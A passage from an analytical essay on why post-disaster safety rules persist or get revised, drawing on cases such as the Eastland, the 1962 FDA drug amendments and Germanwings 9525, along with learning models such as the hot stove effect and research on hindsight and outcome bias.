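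The courts blamed the engineer. In *The Eastland*, a federal appeal ruling, FitzHenry (1935) upheld a finding that the ship was seaworthy if properly handled and that the engineer had distributed the ballast water badly. However, the case was about whether the owner could limit its liability, and the appeal judges accepted the findings of fact because substantial evidence supported them. The ruling is also compatible with Hilton's argument, because a ship whose safety depends on an engineer's guess about water levels has little margin for error, and weight on the top deck reduces that margin further.

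The rules did not require a stability test, and inspectors had no power to demand one. At the inquiry, the commerce secretary asked a senior inspector whether his staff could calculate the metacentric height, a measure of stability, of the ships in his district. The inspector said they could not, but that he thought they should. Within two weeks of the disaster, Chicago was requiring tests of large passenger steamers. On 5 August a team loaded 7,500 hundred-pound sandbags onto one of them, the Christopher Columbus, and moved them all to one side. The ship leaned 12 degrees, which the experts on board considered a success. In 1917 Congress gave supervising inspectors control over increases in passenger numbers. The inquiry's other recommendations, including expert approval of ship designs, eventually became law.

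The lifeboat doctrine therefore easily passes the first of the four tests but fails the second. Adding boats without checking the ships' stability was a mistake. Doing both would have been better, and Schantz's warning could have led Congress to that alternative in 1913. But once the evidence was undeniable, the authorities began to correct the rule within a fortnight.

### The 1962 drug amendments

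Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe malformations in thousands of babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy, most of them in Europe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could already refuse unsafe drugs under the law passed after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, and it had not approved thalidomide for sale when the harm became known. The disaster still changed American law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices, misleading advertising and medicines that did not work, but his proposals would probably have failed without thalidomide. Congress passed the drug amendments unanimously in 1962. This case fits Carrigan and Coglianese's point about lawmakers reviving old projects after a disaster.

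The amendments required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe. Companies now had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug, whereas previously they could start if the agency raised no objection within a set period. The amendments also gave the FDA more control over trials in people and generally required researchers to obtain patients' consent.

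The most famous of these requirements, proof that a drug works, has little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The stricter controls on trials responded more directly to the disaster, since the American company had given the drug to doctors before it was approved.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an estimate of what the amendments had cost. He counted new chemical entities, drugs based on a compound that nobody had sold before:

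| Average per year | 1951–1954 | 1955–1958 | 1959–1962 | 1963–1966 | 1967–1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| Other new drugs | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

The number of new chemical entities was rising slightly until the 1962 amendments and then fell by more than half. The number of other new drugs, such as new combinations of existing ones, fell even further, but that decline had begun before the amendments.

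Peltzman concluded that the missing drugs would have been useful. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports that he found the amendments had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the incidence of ineffective ones. He put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. According to an earlier article in Reason, a libertarian magazine sympathetic to his conclusions, he also estimated how much good two more years of testing would do by preventing a disaster like thalidomide.

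A 1977 essay on the website of the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of regulation, says the policy community gave evaluations like Peltzman's an "exceedingly chilly" reception. But economists engaged with the details, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in the journal that had carried his paper. Peltzman's estimate depends heavily on two assumptions.

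Peltzman assumed that the amendments caused most of the fall. But companies may have become more cautious after thalidomide without any new law, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made. Researchers can separate these causes by comparing the United States with a country such as Britain, where companies drew on the same science under different rules. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon concluded that regulatory changes had been a major factor in making drug innovation more expensive and risky. They also found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. Their conclusion allows for other causes, so some of the loss that Peltzman counted might have happened without the amendments.

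Peltzman also took what doctors and patients chose to buy as evidence of what a drug was worth. Reason expected the FDA's defenders to reject this premise, and they would have a good argument. A patient who recovers after taking a pill can't tell whether she would have recovered without it, and her doctor often can't either, which is why researchers run controlled trials. If buyers are poor judges, Peltzman's method underestimates the harm that useless drugs did before 1962, and so overestimates the net cost of the amendments.

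But the delay was real, and by 1976, according to the Cato Institute, development times had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade. People who die because of such a delay usually don't know that a drug in testing would have saved them, so nobody can identify them. In the 1980s, however, thousands of people dying of AIDS knew which drugs they were waiting for. In October 1988, activists from ACT UP demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access.

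The FDA had already begun to loosen its rules. In 1987 it gave seriously ill patients easier access to experimental drugs outside trials, and in 1988 it issued rules to speed up the testing of drugs for life-threatening illnesses. In 1992 it adopted accelerated approval. This lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on an indirect measure, such as a blood test, if it then runs further trials to confirm that patients benefit. The same year, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in 1997 Congress wrote a fast-track process into law.

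*Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, and that the benefit to consumers from easier entry for generic drugs after 2017 outweighed the lost innovation. It adds that studies of FDA regulation need to include what people take while they wait for a drug to be approved, which is often an unapproved treatment that may be unsafe or useless.

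The 1962 amendments look like a sound doctrine that officials applied too uniformly for too long. The later reforms kept the requirement to prove that a drug works, but reduced how much proof a company needed before it could sell a drug to patients who might die waiting. Still, this case comes closer to lock-in than the lifeboats do. Peltzman's serious estimate of the harm was available by 1973, but the main reforms came between 1987 and 1992. If that estimate was even roughly right, patients with fatal illnesses waited about fifteen years for exceptions that the FDA could have made much earlier.

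### Locked cockpit doors and Germanwings 9525

After hijackers seized the cockpits of four airliners on 11 September 2001, American officials quickly agreed that aircraft needed stronger cockpit doors. In February 2002 a conference of ministers in Montreal recommended them for the rest of the world. International rules now require large passenger aircraft to have a cockpit door that resists bullets, grenade shrapnel and forced entry, and that either pilot can lock from inside. The *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, explains that regulators later adjusted the rules to allow for sudden loss of cabin pressure, pilots who collapse and faulty locks, but never fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit.

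The aircraft that crashed in 2015 had a typical cockpit door. A crew member outside typed a code, a buzzer sounded in the cockpit, and a pilot let the person in. If the pilots had collapsed, the crew could enter an emergency code, and after 15 seconds without a response the door unlocked for five seconds. However, a pilot could cancel any request by moving a switch to "lock", which disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could do this repeatedly. This would keep out both a hijacker who had forced the code out of a flight attendant and a captain trying to return to the cockpit.

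On 24 March 2015, Germanwings flight 9525 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf when the captain left the cockpit. Half a minute later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He did not answer the buzzer, the intercom or the air traffic controllers. Near the end, the cockpit recorder picked up violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps less than eleven minutes after the captain had left, and all 150 people on board died.

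Pilots had deliberately crashed airliners before the stronger doors existed, sometimes with a colleague beside them who could not stop them. More recently, in November 2013, the captain of a LAM Mozambique flight was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot was set to descend to the ground, while people outside knocked and tried to get in. The plane crashed in Namibia, killing 33 people. Investigators there did not publish their final report until March 2016, a year after the Germanwings crash, so the case for change was less complete in 2015 than it looks now.

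Yet a cockpit door can also protect a flight from its own pilot. In March 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight became incoherent and walked out of the cockpit. He tried to get back in with his code while his co-pilot and an off-duty captain kept control of the aircraft, and passengers restrained him.

The BEA considered several ways to keep a pilot from being locked out, including fingerprint readers, a key carried by the pilot, and a door behind the toilet so that pilots never have to leave the secure area. It concluded that each would weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit, and it recommended no change to the doors. A task force set up by the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) saw no need for immediate changes either. FlightGlobal reports that the task force found no suitable replacement for the manual lock, a backup that crews at ten European airlines used about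 once in 250,000 flights.

The BEA focused its recommendations on the co-pilot's illness instead. He had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms. A doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but nobody told the airline or the authorities. The BEA proposed closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness, clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and financial protection for pilots who lose their licence, so that they have less reason to hide an illness.

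The decision to keep the doors rested on judgement. The BEA considered hijackers a greater threat than suicidal pilots, but no one can count the lives that locked doors have saved by deterring attacks and compare them with the 183 lost on the German and Mozambican flights. The judgement still seems reasonable. The attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, so preventing just one attack on that scale in several decades would save more lives than were lost in the two crashes.

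### The rule requiring two people in the cockpit

Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA (2015) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent precautions. When a pilot goes to the toilet, a flight attendant usually stays in the cockpit until the pilot returns. The attendant can open the cockpit door, and the BEA thought that another person's presence might also interrupt a suicidal pilot's thinking. EASA called the recommendation temporary and promised to review it.

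It did so within a year. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) covers 3,784 respondents, 86 per cent of whom were individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the results, the agency analysed a smaller group of 268, which included airlines, national authorities, trade associations and samples of pilots and cabin crew. Of these, 165 did not think the measures were effective and appropriate, 81 did, and 22 had no opinion. Respondents who saw new risks most often mentioned security, because the cockpit door now opened more often and to more people. They also mentioned distraction and extra work for cabin crew.

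The Flight Safety Foundation reports that in July 2016 EASA began to let airlines assess the risks themselves and decide whether to keep the rule requiring two people in the cockpit. SWISS, which belongs to the same group as Germanwings, was among the airlines that dropped it, according to 50SkyShades' *SWISS two-persons-in-the-cockpit rule to be abolished*.

On 18 May 2026, the agency reversed its position. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommends having two people in the cockpit at all times as the preferred approach. The emphasis has moved from suicide to pilots who become incapacitated while alone, and the list of relevant events now includes a 2024 Lufthansa incident. EASA also reports that two-person policies at airlines, including those in the United States, China and Japan, have not introduced risks that outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out of the cockpit.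 The recommendation is still not mandatory, and national authorities may accept an alternative that an airline can show is equally safe.

The agency relaxed its post-disaster rule in under sixteen months, which is almost the opposite of lock-in. But a quick revision isn't necessarily a good one. The 2016 survey collected opinions, many from people the rule was meant to keep under watch. Some of the evidence that EASA used in 2026 was already available. In 2015 its own task force had noted that airlines in many countries had long used the procedure without reporting any problems. If the agency was right to bring the recommendation back, it had probably learned too little from Germanwings the first time.

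### Why some rules were easier to correct

None of these rules passes all four tests, although all of them did visible harm. Visible harm alone doesn't show that a rule is a mistake. Suppose a rule prevents 20 deaths a year and causes two. Newspapers will report the two because the victims can be identified, but repealing the rule would lead to 18 more deaths each year. Officials should prevent the two deaths if they can do so without losing the protection for the 20. Failing to look for such a remedy can be a mistake even when the original rule is right.

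Officials seem to have corrected these rules faster when the remedy didn't conflict with the original purpose. Inspectors could test a ship's stability without removing lifeboats, and nobody had to argue that people had drawn the wrong lesson from the Titanic. Approving a drug sooner means accepting weaker evidence, which gives up some of the protection that Congress wanted in 1962. Forest managers who let a fire burn similarly accept a danger today to reduce a larger one later. In both cases, officials risked blame for a visible disaster to prevent harm that few people would notice, and reform took decades.

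The visibility of the victims may matter just as much. The Eastland's passengers drowned in the middle of Chicago, while most people who died in 1970 for lack of a drug didn't know one was missing. These two explanations are hard to separate with so few cases, but the Germanwings crash helps a little. Its victims were as visible as the Eastland's, yet regulators refused to change the cockpit door because every change they considered would have made it less secure or cost money for little gain. They added a second person to the cockpit instead, and even that lost support once pilots and airlines began to see it as a security risk.

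## Models of how an early failure fixes a wrong belief

An agency that bans a practice usually stops learning about it, as western foresters did when they gave up light burning. Formal models can isolate the harm this does. Even when a modeller gives a learner a perfect memory, correct arithmetic and no budget to defend, it often ends up with a false belief.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after a remark by Mark Twain. Twain said that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid wisely avoids hot ones afterward, but also avoids cold ones.

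*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) illustrates the mechanism with restaurants. Suppose two people each try a restaurant that is about average. One has a lucky evening, decides the place is excellent and goes back. Her later meals are ordinary, so her opinion falls to roughly the right level. The other has an unlucky evening and never returns, so his opinion stays too low. Their first impressions were equally wrong, but overestimates are likely to be corrected and underestimates are not (LeMens et al., 2019). Across many diners, the average opinion ends up too low, even though nobody panicked or misremembered anything.

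Denrell and March show that ordinary learning can make an organisation cautious, though people usually attribute such caution to its culture or its dislike of change. They also show that this learning works against risky and new options in particular. A risky option's first few results are more likely to mislead because its results vary, and a new option often goes badly until people have had some practice.

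The bias shrinks if the learner adapts slowly or imprecisely, or forgets some of what happened. But such a learner also takes longer to abandon options that really are bad.

Better reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell showed that a risk-neutral learner can come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff, even while following the best possible learning policy. The learner takes more risks if it can see what the rejected option would have paid. An agency can sometimes get this information from another country that still allows the practice.

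However, that works only if somebody is still trying the practice. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a collective version of the effect, in which people rely on a shared rating and are less likely to add to it when it is low, so a rating that is too low is slow to be corrected. They tested the idea in an online experiment and on more than 160 million ratings from sites such as Amazon and Yelp. Agencies that all avoid a practice because of one agency's accident would also get little new evidence to correct their belief, although safety rules are very different from online reviews.

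### Cutting back instead of stopping

After a failure, agencies often do less of something without giving it up. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that cutting back in this way is enough to bias beliefs. In his main example, an option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results average above zero, but only once more if they average below zero. The learner then takes a simple average of all the results. About 59 per cent of learners end up with an average below zero, and the mean average across all learners is −0.14.

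This happens because fewer results follow a bad start, so it counts for more in the final average. Suppose the first two results average +1, for a total of 2. Ten more results should add about zero, so the final average should be about 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two results average −1 instead, only one more result follows, and the final average should be about −2/3, or −0.67.

When the learner's dividing line is the true average, as here, the average error is

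−σ√k(h − l) / [√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)]

where k is the number of first trials, h and l are the numbers of further trials after a good and a bad start, and σ is the standard deviation of the results. The error grows as results become more variable. It disappears if h and l are equal, and it fades as trials accumulate. Denrell also proves that the direction of the error doesn't depend on the bell curve. For any distribution of payoffs with a finite average, sampling more after better results produces averages that are too low.

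If the learner instead samples more after a bad start, the final estimate is too favourable on average. So an agency that responds to an accident by running many tests avoids the hot stove effect and might even err slightly towards leniency.

A more sophisticated, Bayesian learner starts with an explicit estimate, called a prior, and revises it by the rules of probability, giving less weight to small samples. Denrell proves that, averaged across many such learners, beliefs show no bias. But if payoffs and priors both follow bell curves, most of the learners still end up below the average of the prior. In his simulations with the same pattern of two trials followed by ten or one, 53 per cent did so, and 58 per cent did when the payoffs were noisier.

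Both results can hold because the pessimists have little evidence, so their estimates end up only slightly too low, while the optimists are fewer but their estimates are further from the middle. The small size of the pessimists' error doesn't help when the decision is yes or no, because a regulator whose estimate is slightly on the wrong side of its limit bans the practice just as completely as one whose estimate is far beyond it.

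### A worked example

Suppose an institution allows a practice as long as it estimates the chance of a failure in any year at under 15 per cent. The true chance is 5 per cent, so the practice is acceptable. The institution doesn't know this and begins with an estimate of 10 per cent, held about as firmly as if it had already watched the practice for ten years and seen one failure. Statisticians write this prior as Beta(1,9). After each year, the new estimate is

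(1 + failures so far) / (10 + years so far)

If the first failure comes in year t, the estimate becomes 2/(10 + t). The timing of that failure decides what happens:

| Year of first failure | Share of institutions | Estimate afterwards | Result | Clean years needed to lift the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 18.2% | Ban | 3 |
| 2 | 4.8% | 16.7% | Ban | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 15.4% | Ban | 1 |
| 4 | 4.3% | 14.3% | Allowed | None |

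About 14 per cent of identical institutions (1 − 0.95³) therefore ban an acceptable practice because their first failure came early. Roughly another 4 per cent ban it because they have a second failure within the first ten years. The others, facing the same danger, keep it for at least ten years.

None of these institutions reasoned badly. Given its prior, an institution that sees a failure in the first year should estimate the risk at 18 per cent, which is over the limit. But the ban ends the trials, so the estimate never changes. Three further years without a failure would bring it down to 2/14, or 14.3 per cent, which is low enough to lift the ban. A practice this safe has an 86 per cent chance of going three years in a row without a failure.

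Waiting would avoid most of these mistaken bans, but it has the drawback Denrell and March describe. If every institution collected five years of results before deciding, only about 2 per cent would ban the practice at that point. But if the true failure rate were 30 per cent, twice the limit, 53 per cent of the institutions that waited would still allow the practice after five years, compared with 31 per cent of those that acted at once.

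The example also assumes that each institution learns only from its own record. If a hundred of them pooled their results, the early failures would hardly matter. An early failure does the most damage when one institution sets the rule for everyone, because then no one else is making the comparison.

### Why a ban gets harder to lift

The institution may keep its rule even after good evidence against it arrives, perhaps from abroad, because by then it has hired and trained people to enforce the rule and other organisations have spent money to comply. Economists call this sort of process "increasing returns", meaning that each step along a path makes the next step more attractive than leaving the path.

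*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and half naturally prefer technology A while half prefer B. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. If A gets far enough ahead, its improvements outweigh even the B buyers' preference, and from then on everyone chooses A. Arthur shows that one technology or the other must eventually take over this way, that an observer can't predict which, and that the winner may be the worse one. After that the gap keeps widening, so a small subsidy for the loser changes nobody's choice.

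Both technologies can survive in versions of the model where the improvements eventually run out. Similarly, a safety rule may remain open to competition if its advantages stop growing after a few years.

Arthur thinks the most common real case of lock-in is simpler than his model. People choose a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, but by the time those conditions change, machinery and users have adapted to the old choice. One of his examples is FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s. Many safety doctrines probably get stuck this way, since a rule can be reasonable when an institution adopts it and harmful later.

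In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argues that the same forces are at least as strong in government. He takes four sources of increasing returns from Arthur: high start-up costs, learning through use, the benefit of doing what others do, and the wish to back the likely winner. A safety rule can have all four. An inspectorate is expensive to set up but much cheaper to run for another year. Inspectors get better at enforcing the rule, and manufacturers design their equipment around it. Young professionals who expect the rule to last train for careers under it, which gives them a reason to defend it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur finds that such expectations can make lock-in worse even when they are rational.

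Rising costs can keep officials from dropping a mistaken rule if they look only a few years ahead, as Pierson thinks politicians typically do. Suppose, with invented figures, that dropping the rule would save $10 million a year, and that switching would cost $20 million in the rule's first year and $5 million more each year after that. An official who counts only the next five years of savings expects to save $50 million, so switching looks like a loss from the eighth year on, when it would cost at least $55 million. An official who counts twenty years of savings would still want to switch in year 30, when it would cost $165 million and save $200 million.

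Pierson gives other reasons why governments correct mistakes poorly. They have no equivalent of a price to show that something is going wrong. When a policy fails, people often can't tell which part of a complicated system caused the failure, and they tend to notice facts that fit what they already believe. The procedures for changing a law also usually favour leaving it alone.

Liebowitz and Margolis would reply that only correctable errors matter, and Pierson accepts this as a fair standard for someone choosing a policy. But he argues that a researcher who wants to know why a society ended up where it did also has to explain the errors that nobody could have avoided. *Path Dependence* observes, though, that the idea has been stretched to cover almost any process in which someone can claim to find increasing returns. A researcher has to identify the switching costs and show that they rose,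 because a rule's age isn't evidence that they did. For example, the cost of letting a forest fire burn rises with each house that people build in the forest.

The remedy depends on which mechanism is at work. If an institution keeps a rule for lack of evidence, a modest trial could change it. If it keeps the rule because of what people have invested, even a successful trial may change very little, and somebody will have to pay for the switch. American fire suppression seems to have persisted at first for lack of evidence, and later more because of budgets and homes.

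### Learning from one event

The Beta example makes learning too easy by assuming that everyone knows which practice failed. After a real disaster, an institution first has to decide what the event was evidence about. The Titanic carried too few lifeboats, but its crew also launched many of them half full. An inquiry could reasonably have put more weight on either fact.

A single disaster often can't establish which explanation of its cause is right. Suppose investigators consider two explanations equally likely beforehand, and the disaster was twice as probable under the first as under the second. They should then favour the first by two to one, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that the second is right. Evidence from further disasters would help distinguish the two, but everyone wants to avoid further disasters.

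An institution can't easily write a rule that gives lifeboats two-thirds of the weight and drills one-third. It could require both, but its budget is limited and its staff need to know which comes first. March and colleagues assess methods of learning from rare events for reliability and validity. Roughly, a reliable method leads people to a shared and stable interpretation, and a valid one leads them to a correct interpretation. March and colleagues conclude that the methods they observed don't guarantee agreement, valid knowledge, or even the organisation's survival.

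Agreement about what caused a disaster is useful, because inspectors who disagree will enforce different rules. But it can also make a wrong interpretation harder to discover. Once an agency has settled on a cause, it will probably design its accident forms and training around that cause, and its later records will contain little evidence about the alternatives. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the agency has stopped testing an explanation rather than a practice. The same thing could happen under a lax rule if the agency agreed that the disaster was a freak event.

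### Do strict rules outlast lax ones?

The hot stove effect implies that an overly strict rule should last longer than an overly lax one. A lax rule lets a dangerous practice continue, so further accidents provide evidence against the rule, whereas a strict rule stops the practice and with it the evidence that could correct the rule. In the worked example, if the true failure rate were 30 per cent, about 89 per cent of institutions would ban the practice within ten years, and the rest would keep having failures until they did. But if the rate were 5 per cent, an institution that wrongly banned the practice would never lift the ban without new trials.

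The historical cases fit this prediction only loosely. Fire suppression lasted for decades, and patients with fatal illnesses waited about twenty-five years after the 1962 drug amendments for faster access to new drugs. By contrast, Chicago began requiring stability tests within two weeks of the Eastland disaster. But the two-person cockpit rule was one of the stricter responses, and European regulators relaxed it in under sixteen months. Airlines and pilots dealt with that rule every day and could complain about it.

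People don't always correct lax rules quickly either. Nobody tested the Eastland's stability in the eleven years after it first nearly capsized. For accidents to lead to the correction of a lax rule, they have to be fairly frequent, and people have to connect them with the rule and then act. Past success can delay this. In *Confidence Freeze* (2026), an experiment on repeated choices, people who had done very well early on were slower to change course as their losses mounted. Laboratory evidence on the hot stove effect itself is mixed, according to Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*.

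The prediction can reverse when accidents are rare and very large. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* finds that learners can come to favour a risky option that usually goes slightly well and occasionally goes very badly, because many of them haven't yet had the bad outcome. For example, if a practice has a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year, about 82 per cent of the institutions that use it will have had no disaster after ten years, but about 64 per cent will have had one within fifty.

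A clean record is weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no method can reliably estimate the total probability of outcomes absent from a sample with small relative error, unless it makes assumptions about how the outcomes are distributed. An institution that has never had a catastrophe therefore can't estimate how likely one is from its record alone, and also needs some theory of how catastrophes happen.

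### When the next accident could be unrecoverable

If accidents correct lax rules and nothing corrects strict ones, a government might conclude that it should err towards laxity, but this works only if someone can revise the rules after an accident. A shipping authority can do so after a ship sinks. Some people fear that an accident with a powerful AI system could destroy the institution responsible for the rules or permanently take control out of human hands, in which case nobody could tighten them afterwards.

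Reopening a banned practice is also harder to justify when some failures are unrecoverable. Suppose that in the worked example one failure in fifty is unrecoverable. For an institution that had its first failure in year 1, the true risk of an unrecoverable failure during the three trials needed to lift the ban would be about 0.3 per cent. But the institution still estimates the yearly failure rate at 18 per cent, so it would put that risk at about 1 per cent. It might accept this if the worst outcome were the loss of one factory, but it would be right to refuse if a country could be lost, even if it suspected that its ban was too strict.

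This argument could justify strict rules for almost any new technology, since a cautious person can imagine an unrecoverable accident from most of them. Strict rules also cause losses that no one can reverse. When the FDA changed its rules, it was too late for patients who had died waiting for a drug, but the FDA still existed and could make the change. So the case for strictness is strongest where there is a specific reason to think that an accident would prevent any later correction, and it weakens as that reason becomes more speculative.

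Sometimes an institution can test a practice without risking the accident it fears. The sandbag test on the Christopher Columbus worked because sandbags can match the weight of passengers. A small trial is much less informative when the effects that matter appear only at full scale or, as with light burning, after decades.

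## Experiments on how people learn from disasters

The learners in these models reason correctly and still reach wrong conclusions. Real people also make errors in reasoning. Psychologists have studied how people explain a bad outcome, how they judge the chance of another, and whether they then change what they do. Other researchers have failed to replicate some of the best-known findings.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

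Knowing that a ship sank makes it harder for an investigator to work out how dangerous the ship looked beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff gave more than 350 students at two Israeli universities short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave one of the outcomes as what had happened, and for three of these groups the sentence was false.

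Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Hindsight bias, the tendency for an outcome to seem more likely once people are told it happened, appeared in all 24 comparisons across the events and averaged 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts students thought were important. According to one line in the account, British officers learned caution only after sharp setbacks. Students who thought the British had won rated this line's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Accident investigators may judge evidence in the same way, so that a warning looks clearer afterwards than it did at the time.

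Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know the ending. The bias fell only to 9.2 points. When another 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered, knowing the ending still raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

Attempts to repeat the second of these experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) found the bias again with 890 participants. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) found no difference between hindsight and foresight among 431 Brazilians, although pooling all its comparisons produced a small effect. FORRT's online record of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, counts two failures and one success. The bias may be weak when people read about events that mean nothing to them. A disaster in their own country could produce a stronger bias, but these experiments can't show whether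 it would.

Hindsight bias could also make people learn too little. Fischhoff argues that if a disaster seems to have been predictable, people have little reason to ask whether their general understanding of the danger was wrong. They can blame whoever missed the signs. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes underestimating how much one has to learn in this way as a form of overconfidence.

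People also judge a decision by its result when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

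Each student saw both versions of every case, and some repeated an answer they remembered, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues avoided this problem in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) by showing each of 692 online participants only one version of the heart case. The outcome moved their ratings by about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is a large effect in psychology. Even among participants who said outcomes should not count, it moved ratings by 0.64 standard deviations.

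Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when nobody knows what the decision-maker knew. They removed this reason for relying on the outcome by giving the students all the odds, which investigators of a real disaster rarely have. Investigators can partly avoid judging a decision by its outcome if they look for faults that didn't depend on it. The Dragon Bravo review did this when it criticised managers for reaffirming their strategy without documenting any reassessment, which would have been a lapse even if the lodge had survived.

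### Vivid dangers and small probabilities

Many writers on risk say that people overestimate the dangers that make the news. This belief comes largely from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), which asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon to compare pairs of causes of death. The participants could usually pick the more common cause if it killed at least twice as many people as the other. But only 20 per cent of the students knew that strokes killed more Americans than all accidents combined, though the difference was 85 per cent. The students also thought, on average, that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many.

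Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspapers were partly responsible. The local paper they analysed reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, even though suicides were more common.

In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed their data together with two later datasets from Germany and Switzerland. The media covered dramatic causes of death disproportionately in all three countries, but only the American participants of the 1970s overestimated those causes. The combined data were moderately strong evidence against a general bias. People's estimates followed the deaths they knew of in their own social circles much more closely than they followed news coverage.

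This weakens a popular explanation for overreaction, though perhaps less for a new technology than for a familiar disease. Few people will know anyone killed by a new technology, so they will have little personal experience to compare with the coverage. Pachur also accepts that the media can influence what governments discuss and how much people worry. A focusing event can affect both without changing anyone's estimate of the odds.

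A person may also know the odds and ignore them. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that people become less sensitive to probability when an outcome stirs strong feelings. In one of their studies, 40 participants chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The share who preferred the kiss was 35 per cent when they were certain to get their choice and 70 per cent when they had only a 1 per cent chance of getting it. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the study with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51 per cent preferring the kiss when it was certain and 47 per cent when it was unlikely.

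A kiss is very different from a disaster, but studies of unpleasant outcomes also support the idea. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid side effects such as insomnia or memory loss. Each student then chose between drugs with different chances of causing side effects, and between matching chances of losing the sums they had named. The students chose the option with the better expected value 61 per cent of the time when they could lose money, but only 49 per cent when they faced side effects. Many seemed to compare how bad the side effects were and disregard how likely they were.

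Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report a similar result for a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. People offered to pay the same amount to eliminate the risk even when the risk was ten times as large. They also asked for the same payment to face a painful electric shock whether the chance of the shock was 1 or 100 per cent.

Experiments with real discomfort have had less consistent results. Participants in Rottenstreich and Hsee's shock study only imagined the shock, according to *Dreadful possibilities, neglected probabilities*. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) gave people real shocks and found that they weighed probabilities much as people had in earlier studies of lotteries. However, *Money does not stink* found that people were less sensitive to probabilities when they gambled with real unpleasant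 smells than when they gambled with money. Strong feelings seem to make people less sensitive to probability in some settings, but the effect is less dependable than the early studies suggested.

Even without strong feelings, most people have no sense of what very small probabilities mean. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes a study in which people would pay about the same to insure against a 1 in 100,000 risk as against a 1 in 10 million risk. In other experiments, people would pay little or nothing to insure against a risk below some threshold, but far more than the expected loss once the risk was above it. A disaster could push a danger over that threshold in people's minds even if its actual probability has hardly changed, so they may do too little before the disaster and too much afterwards.

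Sunstein expects the same pattern in the public's demand for laws. Sunstein and Zeckhauser support this with examples including shark attacks, terrorism and Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that stood on buried chemical waste. But such episodes became well known partly because people reacted strongly to them, so they can't show how often governments neglect probability.

### Persisting with a bad choice

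Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a choice after it has gone badly. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students played an executive at a company that had given research money to one of its two divisions. After learning how that division had performed, they decided how much of a second sum to give it. Students gave the most when the division had done badly and they, rather than someone else, had made the first choice.

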